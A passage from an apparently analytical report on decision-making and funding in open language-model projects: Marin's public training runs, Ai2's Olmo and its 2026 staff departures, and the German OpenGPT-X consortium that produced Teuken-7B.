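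Computing time is harder to get than a review. According to Marin's instructions for internal developers, someone such as David Hall, the research engineer who helped start the project, must first add a newcomer to Marin's Google cloud account. The newcomer can then start a job with one command, and the instructions don't mention needing an approved pull request. Review therefore seems to be a custom among insiders. An outsider whose proposal passes review still needs an insider to run it, or other processors to run it on.

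Several organisations support Marin. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models started the project and provided its first researchers, and Google gave it time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In mid-2025 Marin joined Open Athena, a non-profit whose founder and chairman is David Siegel. Marin had one full-time employee then and ten a year later, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). It also uses Nvidia processors at the cloud company CoreWeave, according to Marin's *Training on Cloud GPUs*. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and Lori Huang donated the computing power for the largest model, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Donors can influence the project even without a seat on any committee, because the size of their gifts limits the size of the models.

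Outsiders can, without asking anyone, run Marin's code on a processor they already own or enter the speedrun, a contest to find the fastest way to train a model to a given quality. Entrants choose a computing budget and may change the architecture or the training method, and the organisers show which entries give the best quality for each amount of computing. One university course assigned the contest in autumn 2025, with a handout called *Project1*. Marin's Hugging Face page also invites people who want the models to learn something new to upload a dataset or write a prompt that selects suitable text.

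The speedrun lets an outsider make the design decisions for a small model. The organisers still define "quality", and someone with access to the large machines has to decide whether a winning method is worth trying on them. A method that saves time on a model with 130 million weights may fail on one with 30 billion, as Marin's developers found with a recipe they trusted.

### A large run in trouble

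For large models, the developers worked less tidily than their guidelines suggest. According to Marin's retrospective on the 8-billion-weight model, they didn't know the best recipe, so they started with what they had and planned to adapt. They called this the "Tootsie" process, after a sweet whose makers mix some of the previous day's batch into each new one. It worked well enough that they scaled the recipe up to a 32-billion-weight model. The public log *Tootsie 32B* shows that this run was under way by mid-May 2025.

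By June the team consisted of one full-time research engineer and a few PhD students who gave advice when they had time away from their dissertations, according to the Google Open Source Blog. The run began on four groups of processors that Google could take back at any time. When spare capacity ran short, the team continued on three. Developers normally choose the number of text passages in each training step by experiment, but the team briefly reduced it from 8,192 to 7,680 because 8,192 does not divide evenly by three. The team later moved the run to an older machine that Google had reserved for it.

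The bigger problem was the loss, which should fall fairly smoothly during training. In this run it kept jumping up and coming back down, far more often than in the smaller model. Liang posted the curve in public, and many people offered advice. Marin's developers wrote in June that some people told them they were "already doomed", others were less certain, and some whom they trusted said privately that things were probably fine. The developers had reason to continue because the loss recovered quickly after each spike, the model was doing much better than the smaller one had with the same amount of computing, and trial runs with 22 and 70 billion weights had been smooth.

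They did try to calm the spikes. When a spike near step 80,000 failed to recover, they went back to the checkpoint at that step and tried more drastic remedies. Marin's retrospective on the run describes the sequence:

| From step | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Capped the gradient, which measures how strongly the error pulls on the weights, at 0.2 instead of 1.0 | Spikes continued |
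| 72,200 | Capped unusually large changes to the weights | Spikes may have become milder |
| Before 80,000 | Skipped unusually large changes altogether | Spikes continued |
| 80,000, first restart | Rebuilt the optimiser's records of earlier steps | Stable for a few thousand steps, then spikes |
| 80,000, second restart | Replaced the optimiser with a newer one, Muon | Promising at first, then the loss climbed |
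| 80,000, third restart | Added QK-Norm | Spikes stopped |

In the attention layers, a model compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others to determine which tokens are relevant to one another. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys first, so that very large values can't distort the result. Raschka, who writes explanations of model designs, calls it a small change that has become popular because it makes training more stable. The team kept the weights from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, and gradually raised the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) from a low value. The loss jumped once, then recovered within 200 to 300 steps (6.5 billion tokens in the June account, about 10 billion in the later one).

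The developers had known about QK-Norm from the start. Ai2's Olmo team and Google DeepMind, among others, had reported that it helped. "We just thought it wasn't a **necessary** idea, not for us", the developers wrote in the June account, and in the retrospective they blamed "hubris" from their experience with the smaller model.

Some of the people who influenced this decision are known. Luca Soldaini, who had worked on Olmo, suggested skipping the large changes. The retrospective thanks Soldaini and five others, including the former OpenAI researcher Alec Radford, for advice on the spikes. Each restart had its own GitHub issue: 1390 for the rebuilt records, 1380 for Muon and 1395 for QK-Norm. But both accounts use "we" for the choice, and neither mentions a vote or names anyone who objected to the switch. Hall probably carried it out, since the team had only one full-time engineer and Marin's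 model card lists Hall as the contact.

The public gave plenty of advice, but much of it conflicted, so somebody still had to choose. A test would have been the obvious way to settle the argument. By the C = 6ND formula, training the 32-billion-weight model on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 2,100 H100-hours, which a university might manage. A critic with that much computing and a copy of the checkpoint could have shown in a couple of weeks that QK-Norm worked, but only the team had the checkpoint and the machine.

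Developers could later use the speedrun to study the same component with little compute. In September 2025 Calvin Xu published *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, a set of runs on four models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. Xu kept the settings from earlier Llama runs so that people could compare the two designs.

### An accidental cheat and a second ending

The run continued smoothly to step 160,000. The team then began the cooldown, a final phase in which developers lower the learning rate and add better text. The cooldown lasted 32,000 steps. The resulting model did well on most tests, but on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 54.7, about 22 points below the weakest model it was compared with.

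The cause was contamination, meaning that test questions had got into the training data. One collection of mathematics texts included a file of GSM8K test problems. The developers had already changed their software to drop the file, but an older copy remained on their machines. Contamination usually raises a score. Here it apparently lowered it, according to the retrospective, because the model had seen the problems in one format and EleutherAI's Harness presented them in another, with special tags around each calculation.

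Near the end of the same phase, the training loss shifted suddenly, although the loss on separate test texts did not. The developers suspected their method of shuffling. To avoid storing a huge list of shuffled positions, their program calculated each one as

p(x) = (ax + b) mod N

where x is the place in the training order, N is the number of items, and a and b are fixed numbers. Every item comes up exactly once, but the order can be far from random. With N = 1,000, a = 3 and b = 0, the program reads items 0, 3, 6 and so on to the end, then makes two more passes for the rest. If neighbouring items resemble one another, the model gets long stretches of similar text.

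The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the whole phase with a better shuffle and different mathematics texts. Both faults disappeared, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, the GSM8K score from 54.7 to 69.1, and the score on a programming test from 29.3 to 42.7. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the team made them together and also added Python code partway through. Ai2's Olmo 2 still did better on GSM8K, at 76.4.

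The abandoned phase had used 1.074 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than the estimate for SmolLM3's entire training. A company might have discarded the work without telling anyone. Marin's developers published the mistake, its cause and both sets of scores, but they had also found the mistake themselves and decided that a second attempt was worth the computing.

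### Forecasts registered before the run

The team started its 32-billion-weight model with a recipe it trusted and repaired problems as they appeared. In 2026 it began preparing for large runs by training a series of small models, working out how the loss falls as computing increases, and publishing a forecast for the large model. Its Delphi models were the first big test of this approach.

The team then tried it on a mixture of experts with 129 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Before starting, the team registered a predicted final loss of 2.252, according to a post by Liang that Backlist copied in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026). Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a loss of 2.252 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.252, or about 10.5%. The run's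 final loss was slightly lower than predicted, and Hall puts the difference within 1%. Loss falls slowly even when developers add a lot of computing, so the prediction is less exact than that figure suggests, but it is close enough to reveal a serious fault in a run.

Ability is harder to forecast because, according to Marin's notes on Delphi, models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance on many tests. The team therefore predicts the probability that a model assigns to correct answers, which starts to change with less training compute, and then converts that probability into accuracy using a curve fitted to other groups' models.

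Registered forecasts put some limits on the developers in charge, who can't change the target after seeing the result. Outsiders can check the claim without trusting them. But the developers choose which number to forecast, and a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model.

### The 535-billion-weight model

In August 2026 Marin's developers started their largest run, a mixture of experts with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active. It ran on eleven Nvidia systems with 72 processors each, according to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. The developers first trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion weights. The gradients in these models behaved oddly, which would have been much more expensive to discover during the main run. In response, the developers added a small penalty, called z-loss, that keeps the model's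 raw output scores from growing too large.

The ladder used about 1% of the 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations planned for the large model. At SmolLM3's speed, that is still some 30,000 H100-hours, so even this preliminary step took more compute than most volunteers have.

Small experiments also replaced some personal judgement. For the learning rate, the developers fitted a formula to earlier runs:

rate = 0.087571 × T^−0.3461 × H^−0.3448 × √B

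T is the total number of training tokens, H is the width of the model's internal representation and B is the number of tokens per step. With 18 trillion tokens, a width of 6,144 and 46.1 million tokens per step, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for the parts trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. The other matrices use a rate 13/3 times as high. Anyone can check the fit, so disputing a setting like this doesn't require seniority, and a better set of small runs would be a good argument for changing it.

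Other choices still depended on people. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, gives a personal account of the experiments and "judgment calls" behind the design. Each layer has 384 experts, of which eight process a given token, plus two that process every token. The model also has QK-Norm, this time from the first training step. One compromise concerned tokens that the model drops when too many need the same expert at once. According to Huxiu, the developers kept the training passages short, at about 4,000 tokens, partly to spread the work among the experts, and held dropped tokens to around 3%.

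The Marin team also used experiments to choose its mixture of training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes 152 open datasets, sorted into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team trained just over a thousand small models on different mixtures and used the results to estimate how each group affects test scores. The choice of tests therefore affects the large model's training data. So do the choices of a handful of other open-source laboratories, which produced most of the text.

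Held's pipeline also guards against another GSM8K accident by removing any document that shares a run of 13 words with a test answer. This removed 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05% of the original collection. The method catches copies but could miss a reworded problem.

In early September Hall wrote that the run was going "almost boringly well". Open Athena expected pretraining to end on 1 December, but it ended on 5 November. Dial's chart marks several changes during the run, including a new method of passing tokens between processors, an update to the data and two increases in the length of the passages. The team still adapts large runs as they go, but this time it did not have to rescue one.

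Post-training comes next, and Marin has less experience with it. In October the project released Snowball, a smaller mixture of experts with 67 billion weights, as its first major attempt. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Other young laboratories buy private training data and build private software for this stage. Marin's staff chose to do the work in public, which Feuer connects with the project's funding by a non-profit.

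### How much authority outsiders have

People outside Marin's core team have influenced its models. Marin used Soldaini's tip in the 32-billion-weight run within weeks, and QK-Norm was in the literature because other laboratories had published their results. Anyone can read the reasons for a decision while there is still time to object. Outsiders have fewer formal rights at Marin than volunteers had at BigScience, but they have much better information.

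Outsiders can follow the work, but they do not control the large runs. A few people merge the code, grant access to the processors and decide when to abandon a trillion tokens of training. Outsiders can adapt the finished models, but few could afford to retrain the one with 535 billion parameters from scratch. So far, Marin's public process has mainly made the core team's choices visible, though it has also made the team easier to correct.

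The balance of influence may be moving further towards Marin's staff. In 2025 a single engineer was asking strangers about loss spikes. A year later Marin had ten employees, and its accounts of the architecture, data and post-training appeared on Open Athena's blog under individual authors' names. A larger staff needs fewer outside proposals, though it can review more of them.

Huang and Liang both have financial reasons to want strong open models, apart from any scientific benefit. Huang's company sells the processors on which the largest model trained, although the gift came from a family foundation. Liang co-founded Together AI, which sells services for training and running open models, as disclosed in the speaker's biography for Liang's talk *Marin* (2026). Nothing in the public record of the runs suggests that either interest changed a technical decision.

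People who want to do more than read can work their way into the project's core. Liang's university page, *Percy Liang*, asks anyone who wants to do research with Liang to join the Marin community. A newcomer can enter the speedrun, post a careful experiment and become known to the people who grant access, though those people still choose whom to let in.

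## Ai2's Olmo: a research institute and its funders

Marin's developers discuss a model in public while they train it, whereas the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) mostly publishes its work afterwards. Ai2's Olmo researchers gave Marin advice and methods. Ai2 releases each Olmo language model with its weights, training data, code and checkpoints, so Olmo is open source in the strict sense. But salaried staff design the models, and a board and a few donors determine what the staff can afford. In the spring of 2026 Ai2 lost its chief executive and the core of the Olmo team, and the people who built on Olmo had no say in what happened next.

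### From a side project to a salaried team

In autumn 2022 a few Ai2 researchers wanted to train BLOOM, the BigScience model, on another 300 billion tokens, and asked the chip company AMD for help. AMD replied only after ChatGPT came out, and by then the idea looked dated. On 2 February 2023, 40 or 50 researchers held a half-day workshop to decide what to build instead. Three of Olmo's leaders told this story on Interconnects, the newsletter and podcast of their colleague Nathan Lambert. Nobody had ordered the project, and the people who joined it had already committed to other work for that year.

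Circumstances determined much of the first design. AMD provided two million processor-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The team chose a model with 7 billion weights because Meta had just released Llama, whose smallest version was that size. By the end of 2024 the side project had clear leaders. Dirk Groeneveld led pretraining, Kyle Lo and Luca Soldaini led the data work, and Lambert did much of the post-training.

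Only a few people decided which large runs to start. In Interconnects' *OLMo 2 and building effective teams for training language models*, Lambert wrote that many of Ai2's teams were about a tenth the size of their equivalents at large companies, except in core pretraining, where the companies' teams are also small. Lambert explained why companies keep that group small in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. A laboratory can easily add people to collect data or write tests, but all their work has to go into one model, and adding people to the group that makes the final choices of architecture and data "seems impossible".

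Managers could also move people from one task to another. In 2024 Lambert gathered about 20 people to make Tülu 3, a post-training recipe. They worked on it from mid-July until 21 November and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. Lambert kept pressing them to collect more preference data (records of which of two answers is better), and scores rose considerably once they did. Decisions like this meant telling people to drop work they had been leading. Lambert also warns managers not to include someone's work in a model just to give that person a part in it. Volunteers would find both practices hard to accept, since a share in the result is often their only reward.

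The team's worst failure came early in 2024, when a model with 70 billion weights stopped improving after about 1.3 trillion tokens. One cause was how the researchers set the weights' starting values. Their method had looked better than an alternative when they compared the two over 100 to 200 billion tokens, but its weakness appeared only much later in training. To find a remedy, they looked for warning signs that also occurred in their 7-billion-weight model, where they could test a change in about 12 hours. They then compared their settings with those of Amber, a stable model whose makers had published everything. A salaried team needs managers who tolerate expensive failures. Groeneveld said on Interconnects that a team whose runs always succeed isn't trying hard enough, and that he hoped Ai2's management agreed.

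The plan to publish everything also affected the model's design. The team considered a large mixture of experts but found the engineering difficult and doubted that outside researchers could train or modify the result. It stayed with a "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every token, because Olmo was meant above all for other people to study. Outside researchers therefore influenced the architecture without taking part in the decision. Openness also limited the data the team could use. Companies regularly offered to sell Ai2 text but would not let Ai2 release it. Lo said the team could have made faster progress if it had kept its data private.

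### Partners before the experiments, feedback after the release

Outside groups could join the design work only if they came early. Ai2's representative told Linåker and colleagues that partners have to agree on the scope of a collaboration before work starts, because it will "majorly alter the experimentation stage". If a university arrives halfway through with a new dataset or component, the baseline changes and the team may have to repeat ablations. Some unplanned collaborations begin at conferences or when someone new is hired, but they usually remain small tests.

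The author list in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the most recent main release, fits this account. All 30 people in the first group of authors gave Ai2 as an affiliation, and eight of them also named another institution. Academics who helped to design Olmo 3 apparently did so mostly by also holding a position at Ai2.

Outsiders had more influence after a release, when they could find faults. Land and Bartolo studied "glitch tokens", which make a model behave strangely, in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They suspected that these tokens are in the model's vocabulary but rarely appear in its training text. Researchers can check that much more easily when the developer has published the text, as Ai2 has. The finding led Ai2's staff to study how vocabulary affects the stability of training, and their representative told Linåker and colleagues that this improved later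 models. A developer of Korean models also made Ai2's data-analysis tools faster.

Ai2's staff chose which of these findings to act on. They could apply a finding about vocabulary only in a later model, and the research team did not decide the budget for one.

### Who paid for Olmo

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started Ai2 in 2014 and funded it through the company Vulcan. His estate later took over the funding. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, the estate provided more than 95% of Ai2's roughly $100 million annual budget in 2022 and had promised to support the institute in perpetuity. The promise did not specify how much the estate would give each year or what the money was for.

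The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen's instructions provided for and that launched publicly in August 2025. It supports work in AI, bioscience and the environment. Its interests and the board's are hard for outsiders to separate. Ai2's *Board of Directors*, from about 2024, lists seven people, none of them elected by Olmo's users. They include Jody Allen, trustee of the Paul G. Allen Trust, and the chair, Bill Hilf, who then ran the company formerly called Vulcan.

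The same month the fund opened, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for scientific research. This gave Ai2 a second large source of money shortly before its main one became uncertain.

### The departures of 2026

On 12 March 2026 Hilf told Ai2's staff of about 200 that the chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. Peter Clark, one of the institute's first members, took over as interim head. Hilf told GeekWire that he and Farhadi had discussed the move for about six months, and that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to weigh whether philanthropic money was best spent on trying to keep up with those companies.

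Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft. Those newly reported were Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski, all in the first group of authors on the Olmo 3 paper. An Ai2 spokesperson described "a small number of departures". The departures were few for an institute of 200, but they included the leader of pretraining and both leaders of data.

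Lambert left at the start of June to work independently on open models. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3's release in November 2025, and that no further big post-training project of Lambert's got started. Lambert mentions a "rebuild" at Ai2 but does not blame the board or the fund. Lambert wanted a new start and criticised a wider system in which scientists struggle to find support for public-interest work.

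GeekWire reported in March that money had played a part in the departures, but it gave weaker evidence for this than for the departures themselves.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Farhadi wanted to work at a scale Ai2 could not easily afford | Hilf, on the record |
| The board had to weigh whether competing at that scale was a good use of donations | Hilf, on the record |
| Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes and would continue Olmo | Hilf, on the record |
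| The fund is replacing an overall annual grant with grants for individual proposals | Unnamed people who know the situation |
| Future grants will favour applications over open base models | An expectation of the same people |
| The change in funding contributed to the departures | The same people |

A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies, but did not confirm or deny the move to proposals. Neither Hilf nor the spokesperson said that Ai2 would stop training its own models.

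The unnamed people's account is plausible, and it would matter a great deal if true. With an annual grant, Ai2's leaders can decide to spend a year on a new base model. If they have to submit proposals, the fund can choose the climate project and turn down the language model without giving any order about Olmo. The fund still pays for applied open AI work. Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence* describes a project supported by the fund, in which researchers at a sister institute and two partners will build open models for designing biological systems. That fits the prediction, but a single biology grant is weak evidence of what the fund will do for Ai2.

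### What continued

The NSF and Nvidia project, Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), continued. Nvidia provides $77 million of the total. NSF's part is a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the agency stays substantially involved in the work. NSF expects Ai2 to make open-source models that are trained on scientific data and literature and can handle several kinds of input. Noah Smith of Ai2 leads the project with researchers at four universities. One of them is Hajishirzi, who kept a professorship at the University of Washington and whom Ai2's *NSF OMAI* still listed as a co-investigator in April.

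In May the project's new computing cluster near Austin, Texas, began operating. The announcement, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), also introduced Olmo's new research lead, Iz Beltagy, a member of the original team who had returned to Ai2. Clark said in an interview published by Ai2 (2026) that open models "remain fundamental" and that OMAI would produce a next generation of them.

Ai2 has continued to release models and tools, many of the later ones for particular uses. In October 2026 it published AstaBrief, a model with 8 billion weights that writes scientific reports with citations. In November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a weather model into a tool for projecting climate change over the next five to 50 years (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). On 1 December Ai2 released a small research agent, described in its *Introducing DR Tulu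 2*. It is also recruiting a researcher to adapt a model such as Olmo to data from single brain cells, starting with Alzheimer's disease.

None of these releases is a successor to Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion weights, but Ai2 still plans to train new models from scratch. In May, Beltagy listed "scaled pretraining" and new architectures among the team's plans. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights and a new kind of architecture, in March, and EMO, whose experts specialise during pretraining, in May. In October it published Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixtures of experts, which suggests that the team has reconsidered its earlier preference for dense models. Ai2's news from August to November includes no new main Olmo model, and the plans give no size or date. Ai2 has the computing power and the software, but it has not yet shown that the rebuilt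 team can finish a run as large as the old team's.

### What outsiders could keep

People who already used Olmo lost nothing through the departures. By March they had downloaded Ai2's models and other files more than 33 million times. In August Hugging Face agreed to roughly triple the storage it gives Ai2, to nearly two petabytes, so that even the largest datasets and checkpoint collections stay easy to get. The Danish researchers who redesigned FlexOlmo did not depend on anyone staying at Ai2.

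Outsiders could even retrain an Olmo model from scratch. Ai2 trained the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 2 on 4 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that is about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or 190,000 H100-hours at the speed of SmolLM3's training run. The 384 H100s that trained SmolLM3 would need about 20 days. A national computing centre could do this, and it would have the data and code from the start.

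Designing a new model takes much more work than repeating the last one. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work and 18% into the final model. At that ratio, each hour of the final run requires about four and a half hours of experiments, so a new model of the same size could need about 850,000 hours of experiments on top of the final run. Other laboratories can avoid some of this work by reading Ai2's results, but they still have to test whatever is new. They also need people who can judge the results. Although the whole Olmo recipe was free to download, Microsoft hired the people who wrote it.

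Full publication protected the work Ai2 had already done, but it gave users no say over whether Ai2 would do more. However many times they downloaded the models, they could not claim a seat on the board or require the fund to pay for another model. The researchers had some power because they could leave and take their experience with them, but they left individually, which did not help users who wanted the team to stay together.

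There is a good case for leaving these decisions to an institute and its board. The Olmo team recovered from its failed run because the same people could spend months finding the cause. Tülu 3 took 20 people four months of concentrated work, which would be hard to organise among volunteers with other jobs. Users who pay nothing would probably always vote for a larger model. Hilf's question about philanthropic money was a fair one for a board to ask, since an institute with a budget of around $100 million cannot match companies that spend billions, and the same donations could support research on cancer or the climate.

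The arrangement's weakness is that a donor can change its mind faster than researchers can finish a line of work. In March, Hilf told GeekWire that the departures did not affect existing commitments, including the NSF and Nvidia project. The NSF and Nvidia had a stronger hold on Ai2's plans than any other outsiders with an interest in Olmo, because they had paid for five years of work and put its purpose in writing.

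## OpenGPT-X and OpenEuroLLM: work divided by grant agreement

Ai2 designs Olmo with its own staff. Publicly funded projects in Europe more often divide the work on one model among separate institutions, each of which controls its own part. OpenGPT-X, a German project that ran from January 2022 to March 2025, made Teuken-7B this way. OpenEuroLLM, a larger European project, began in February 2025. Switzerland developed its Apertus models in a more centralised way.

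### How a grant allots authority

A ministry or the EU publishes a call describing the work it wants to fund. Institutions that want the money form a consortium and write a proposal, which divides the work into packages such as data, training and evaluation. Each package has a leader, a budget and results due by set dates. Once the funder accepts the proposal, the plan in it becomes binding. Each partner then hires its own staff and answers for its own package. A coordinator collects the reports and deals with the funder, but can't tell another partner's engineers to move to more urgent work. Ai2's managers could do this with their own engineers.

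In EU grants the coordinator also receives the money and passes it on. If one partner fails to do its part, the others must complete the work for the same total grant. Partners can move some money among themselves, but they need a formal amendment to change the agreed tasks substantially or extend the project. They settle their internal affairs in a separate contract, which many EU research consortia adapt from a model called DESCA. Under DESCA, each partner has one vote in a general assembly, and decisions need two thirds of the votes cast. A partner of any size can veto a decision that would severely affect its own work, costs or intellectual property.

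German ministries usually go further and give each partner a separate award for a named sub-project. On its page *OpenGPT-X*, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes its sub-project as developing language models and concepts for using them and connecting them to other systems. Partners also report separately on their sub-projects. A technical library in Hanover holds one such final report, *BMWK-Verbundprojekt*.

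### An open GPT-3 in a cloud programme

The scientists behind OpenGPT-X wanted to build an open, reproducible version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. An interviewee from Fraunhofer IAIS, the applied research institute that led the project, told Linåker and colleagues about starting the proposal with a supervisor in 2021 out of scientific interest. But the money came from a German economics ministry programme for Gaia-X, a European effort to set common rules for storing and sharing data. The project therefore promised, in its official title, a Gaia-X "node" for large language models and new language services. Fraunhofer IAIS's launch announcement, *Startschuss für OpenGPT-X* (2022), listed mobility, finance and media as the fields these services would cover. A team that only wanted an open GPT-3 would probably not have chosen these tasks.

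The total budget was €19 million. The ministry provided €14.9 million, of which €6.3 million went to Fraunhofer.

| Partner | Part in the project |
|---|---|
| Fraunhofer IAIS and Fraunhofer IIS | Leadership, data processing and much of the work on the model |
| Jülich research centre | The main supercomputer and the training software |
| TU Dresden | Evaluation, procedures for saving checkpoints, and a second computing centre |
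| DFKI | Language models and ways to connect them to other systems |
| IONOS, a cloud company | Computing infrastructure |
| Alexander Thamm, a data consultancy | Data management and automation, as planned in 2022 |
| WDR, a public broadcaster, and ControlExpert, an insurance services company | Trial applications |
| Aleph Alpha and the German AI Association | An AI company with models of its own, and an industry body |

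The list of partners changed during the project. The company Alexander Thamm had announced that it would build the data management and automate the creation of models, but *Multilingual and Open Source*, Fraunhofer IAIS's release announcement of November 2024, does not name it as a partner. Silicon Saxony, a regional industry association, still counted ten partners because it listed the two Fraunhofer institutes separately.

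Much of the authority over the model stayed with one partner. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm et al., 2024), the paper on the finished model, has 41 authors, and 23 of them worked at Fraunhofer IAIS. Six were at Jülich, four each at TU Dresden and DFKI, three at Fraunhofer IIS and one at Aleph Alpha. IONOS, WDR, ControlExpert and the industry association had none. Nicolas Flores-Herr, who led the project at Fraunhofer IAIS, said in the Telekom MMS podcast *KI 'Made in Germany'* that WDR and ControlExpert were there to try the models out in prototypes.

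OpenGPT-X depended on a body outside its consortium for computing time. Jülich ran JUWELS, the supercomputer that trained Teuken, but could not simply give the project time on it. According to the Jülich team's account, *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025), the project applied every year to the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, which chose among competing proposals after peer review. The ministry had promised three years of funding, but the reviewers could have left the researchers without a supercomputer in any of those years. BigScience had faced a different constraint on Jean Zay, where a committee could veto particular uses of the machine.

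Training took 800,000 processor-hours, not counting experiments, according to the Fraunhofer interviewee. That equals about nine days on all 3,744 graphics processors in the main AI section of JUWELS. The interviewee thought taxpayers should get something back for this, which was one reason to publish the model.

### From 175 billion weights to 7 billion

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than a year after OpenGPT-X started. Flores-Herr says that the consortium had not expected it, and that the public interest gave the project an enormous push. ChatGPT also changed people's expectations, and a model that merely continued a text, as GPT-3 did, no longer seemed very useful. Meanwhile, developers were turning to smaller models trained on more text, as BigCode had done, and companies wanted models they could run on modest hardware. In its launch announcement, OpenGPT-X had promised a model comparable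 in size to the large American and Asian ones. *OpenGPT-X*, a page by the Dresden and Leipzig AI centre ScaDS.AI, later mentioned models of 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. The model the project released, Teuken, has 7 billion.

This looks like a retreat, but the formula C = 6ND suggests otherwise. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens:

GPT-3: 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ operations

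Teuken: 6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations

The consortium trained a model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3 on 20 times as much text, using about 80% as much computing. It had roughly the resources for the original plan but used them in a way researchers had learned was better.

The engineers changed much else during the project. They began with the training software that BigScience had adapted, which was well documented and had an active community. They later moved to Nvidia's own version and cut the time per training step by 75%. Jülich and Dresden first kept separate instructions and settings for their machines, then merged them so that researchers could move work between the two sites.

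The team changed its training plan partway through. After 2.85 trillion tokens, Ali and colleagues trained two copies of the model up to 3 trillion, one on the original mixture and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages in English. The second copy did 3% better on average across languages, although the new text was all English, so the team adopted it. The team had planned to stop at 3 trillion tokens but doubled its target after Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion. It compared three learning-rate schedules and chose the one with the lowest loss.

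Researchers could still revise technical decisions under the grant, but it fixed the roles, money and dates more firmly. The three-year project received a three-month extension, to 31 March 2025. The extension apparently brought no extra money, since in November 2024 the ministry put its total contribution at about €14 million, slightly less than the €14.9 million announced at the launch.

OpenGPT-X was still slow. It released the first Teuken models in November 2024, almost three years after it started and more than three years after the proposal. Ai2 released its first Olmo models a year after its researchers planned them at a workshop. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenGPT-X also had to develop applications and infrastructure, and published research on several other questions. But those extra duties came with the grant. Penke and colleagues, who worked inside the project,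 advise others to run focused, specialised projects instead of trying to cover every area.

### What 24 languages gained

At the launch, the consortium planned to cover German, English, French, Spanish and Italian, but Teuken covers all 24 official EU languages. ÖAW-ITA's *Ein nicht-englisches KI-Sprachmodell* (2024), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, explains why politicians care about language coverage. Models trained mainly on American English tend to work less well in other languages, and they bring American cultural influence with them.

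The researchers built a tokeniser for the purpose, using an equal number of documents from each language. They measured its "fertility":

F = T / W

where T is the number of tokens and W the number of words in a text. If a tokeniser cuts 100 Finnish words into 250 pieces, F is 2.5, and the model has to do more work than with an F of 2. Teuken's tokeniser had similar or lower fertility than its rivals in 19 of the 24 languages. Flores-Herr puts the saving in energy at up to 40% when people use the model in several languages.

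TU Dresden and its partners also translated standard English tests into 20 other languages. Ali and colleagues used four of these tests to compare Teuken with other models of similar size. The scores below are averages out of 100 for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Languages tested | Teuken 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Salamandra 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 52.7 |
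| Six widely spoken | 59.8 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| Fifteen others | 55.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 49.2 |

Teuken did best in languages such as Slovenian and Estonian, where the European project had most to add, using well under half as much training text as Llama. Llama and Mistral were better in English, German and the other large languages. Llama also scored far higher on the general knowledge test (57.6 against 45.4), and Teuken was noticeably weak at mathematics and programming. The consortium chose the tests and left out models trained to imitate larger ones, so Teuken's narrow overall lead over Llama means little, though its advantage in the smaller languages is more convincing.

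Including a language in a model is a political commitment, and researchers can fulfil it to very different degrees. The tests do not cover Croatian, Irish or Maltese, and Maltese made up 0.09% of the training text, or about 5 billion tokens.

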